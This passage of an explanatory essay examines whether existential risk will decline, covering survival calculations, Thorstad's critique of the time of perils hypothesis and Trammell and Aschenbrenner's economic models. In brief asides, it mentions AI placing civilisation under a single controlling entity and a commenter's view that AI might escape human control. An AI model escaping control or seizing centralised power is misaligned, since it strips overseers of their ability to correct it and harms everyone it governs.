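The limit applies to the average hazard since 1945, so if the hazard has been rising, it could be well above the limit today. For a danger that has existed for only four years, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.75 a year, or a 53 percent chance of catastrophe within a year.

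### Two futures with the same past

More data would narrow the estimate of today's hazard, but would not show whether long-run survival is possible. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year from 2026 until 2100. If it then stays constant forever, the cumulative hazard grows without limit, but if it falls by 1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard after 2100 adds up to only 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

| Survival from 2026 to | Constant after 2100 | Falling after 2100 |
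|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| 2200 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| 3100 | 0.342 | 0.840 |
| Forever | 0 | 0.840 |

Any observation that depends only on the hazard up to 2100, such as the absence of a catastrophe or the number of near misses, has the same probability on both paths. A researcher who gave the two paths even odds in 2026 would therefore still give them even odds in 2100. The researcher would know the hazard for every year up to then, but not whether S(∞) is 0 or 0.84.

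However long the record, the hazard after it could follow a path with a finite total or one with an infinite total. Even a hazard that had fallen for centuries could level off the following year. Once the two paths separate, survival is evidence for the falling one, but this evidence builds slowly. It shifts the odds towards the falling path by less than 4 percent by 2200, and by a factor of about 2.5 after 1,000 years.

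Researchers therefore need a theory of why the hazard changes before they can say anything about the distant future, and their results depend heavily on which theory they choose. Growiec and Prettner accept that people may come to spend enough on safety to bring the hazard down, unless something such as poor coordination prevents it, but their simulations use hazards that rise with consumption. One of these hazards has a fixed upper bound, so if consumption keeps growing, it settles at a positive level and long-run survival is impossible. With suitable parameters, such a hazard could closely match the early, rising part of a Kuznets curve, so researchers could not tell the two apart using present data.

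### Will the danger pass?

*High risk, low reward* quotes a passage in which Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets that discover science and suddenly gain the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on their actions and survive, while others perish. Parfit and Ord developed the idea that humanity is living through such a period of danger.

The claim that the hazard will fall can mean two things. The hazard might drop to a low level and stay there, or it might keep falling fast enough for the cumulative hazard to be finite. If the risk settles at 0.1 percent a century, the probability of surviving forever is zero, but those who reach that level survive another 100,000 years on average. Thorstad's argument about the value of safety concerns the first case, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theorem concerns the second.

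Thorstad doubts that the usual reasons for expecting even a drop in the hazard are strong enough. One is that humanity will become wiser, and Ord hopes that it will acquire collective virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that the largest nations already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting the world would make reducing the risk at most 20 times as important to them. Governments are also unlikely to become much more patient than their voters. Even if unity cut the hazard twentyfold, the reduction would happen only once. A risk of 20 percent a century would fall to about 1 percent, and the total hazard would still be infinite.

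Settling other planets might also reduce the risk of extinction. If ten settlements each faced an independent 20 percent risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but the people most worried about extinction mainly fear engineered pathogens and AI, which could travel between planets. If there were a 1 percent chance per century of a catastrophe that reached every settlement, building more settlements could never lower the risk below 1 percent. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but people probably won't build them for many millennia.

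Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. A reader of Harris's summary objected that this is the main reason people expect the risk to fall. Another replied that the idea depends on an unproven belief in an almost all-powerful AI.

Another commenter on the summary argued, without assuming such an AI, that once a civilisation has developed nearly every technology it can, new inventions will no longer surprise it and it can build defences against all the known dangers. A lasting risk of 10 percent a century would then require a threat with no affordable defence, and the commenter put the chance that one exists at perhaps 20 percent. The argument is a good reason to expect transition hazard to end, since that hazard comes from new discoveries, but state hazard would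 continue unless the defences were perfect. A different commenter thought AI systems might escape human control in any century, as long as they remained much more intelligent than people.

### How far does the economic reply succeed?

Thorstad considers the existential risk Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But in Aschenbrenner's first model, consumption drives the hazard. That assumption fits climate change better than AI or engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as technology advances. Thorstad adds that economists can't replace consumption with technology and expect the same theorem to hold, because technology in that model helps produce both consumption and safety.

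Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without a strong defence. They believe their later model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the first one. It does withstand his criticism about the role of technology, because their later theorem covers a hazard that rises with technology itself.

Their reply is weaker on whether enough safety can be achieved at all, however much society spends. Thorstad gives the example of asteroids. Stockpiling food offers some protection, but full safety would require the ability to deflect them. Ord and others oppose developing that ability because miners or armies might use it, and could be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. The later model assumes that such dangers from safety research never become serious enough to stop restraint from outweighing the danger of new technology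 (β is greater than α). A comment on the post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* makes a similar point about the first model, whose conclusions depend on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast.

The later model also leaves Thorstad's objection about real governments largely unanswered, because its planner faces no elections and cannot leave safety to other countries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have shown that long-run survival is possible even if technology keeps creating new dangers, which earlier defenders of the hypothesis had not shown. Whether survival is likely depends on how well safety measures work and how well governments choose them, and the theorem takes both as given.

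Even if the model is correct, the danger may pass slowly. At the long-run rate of decline in the simulation, the hazard would take about 1,300 years to fall from its peak to 0.1 percent a century. Defenders of the hypothesis usually have a few centuries in mind, although the hazard would be falling throughout the longer period.

There is some evidence that people buy more safety as they grow richer. Clancy cites the rising share of research spending that goes to health and the sharp increase since 1970 in the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations. But most of this spending protects people from ordinary illness, accidents and pollution.
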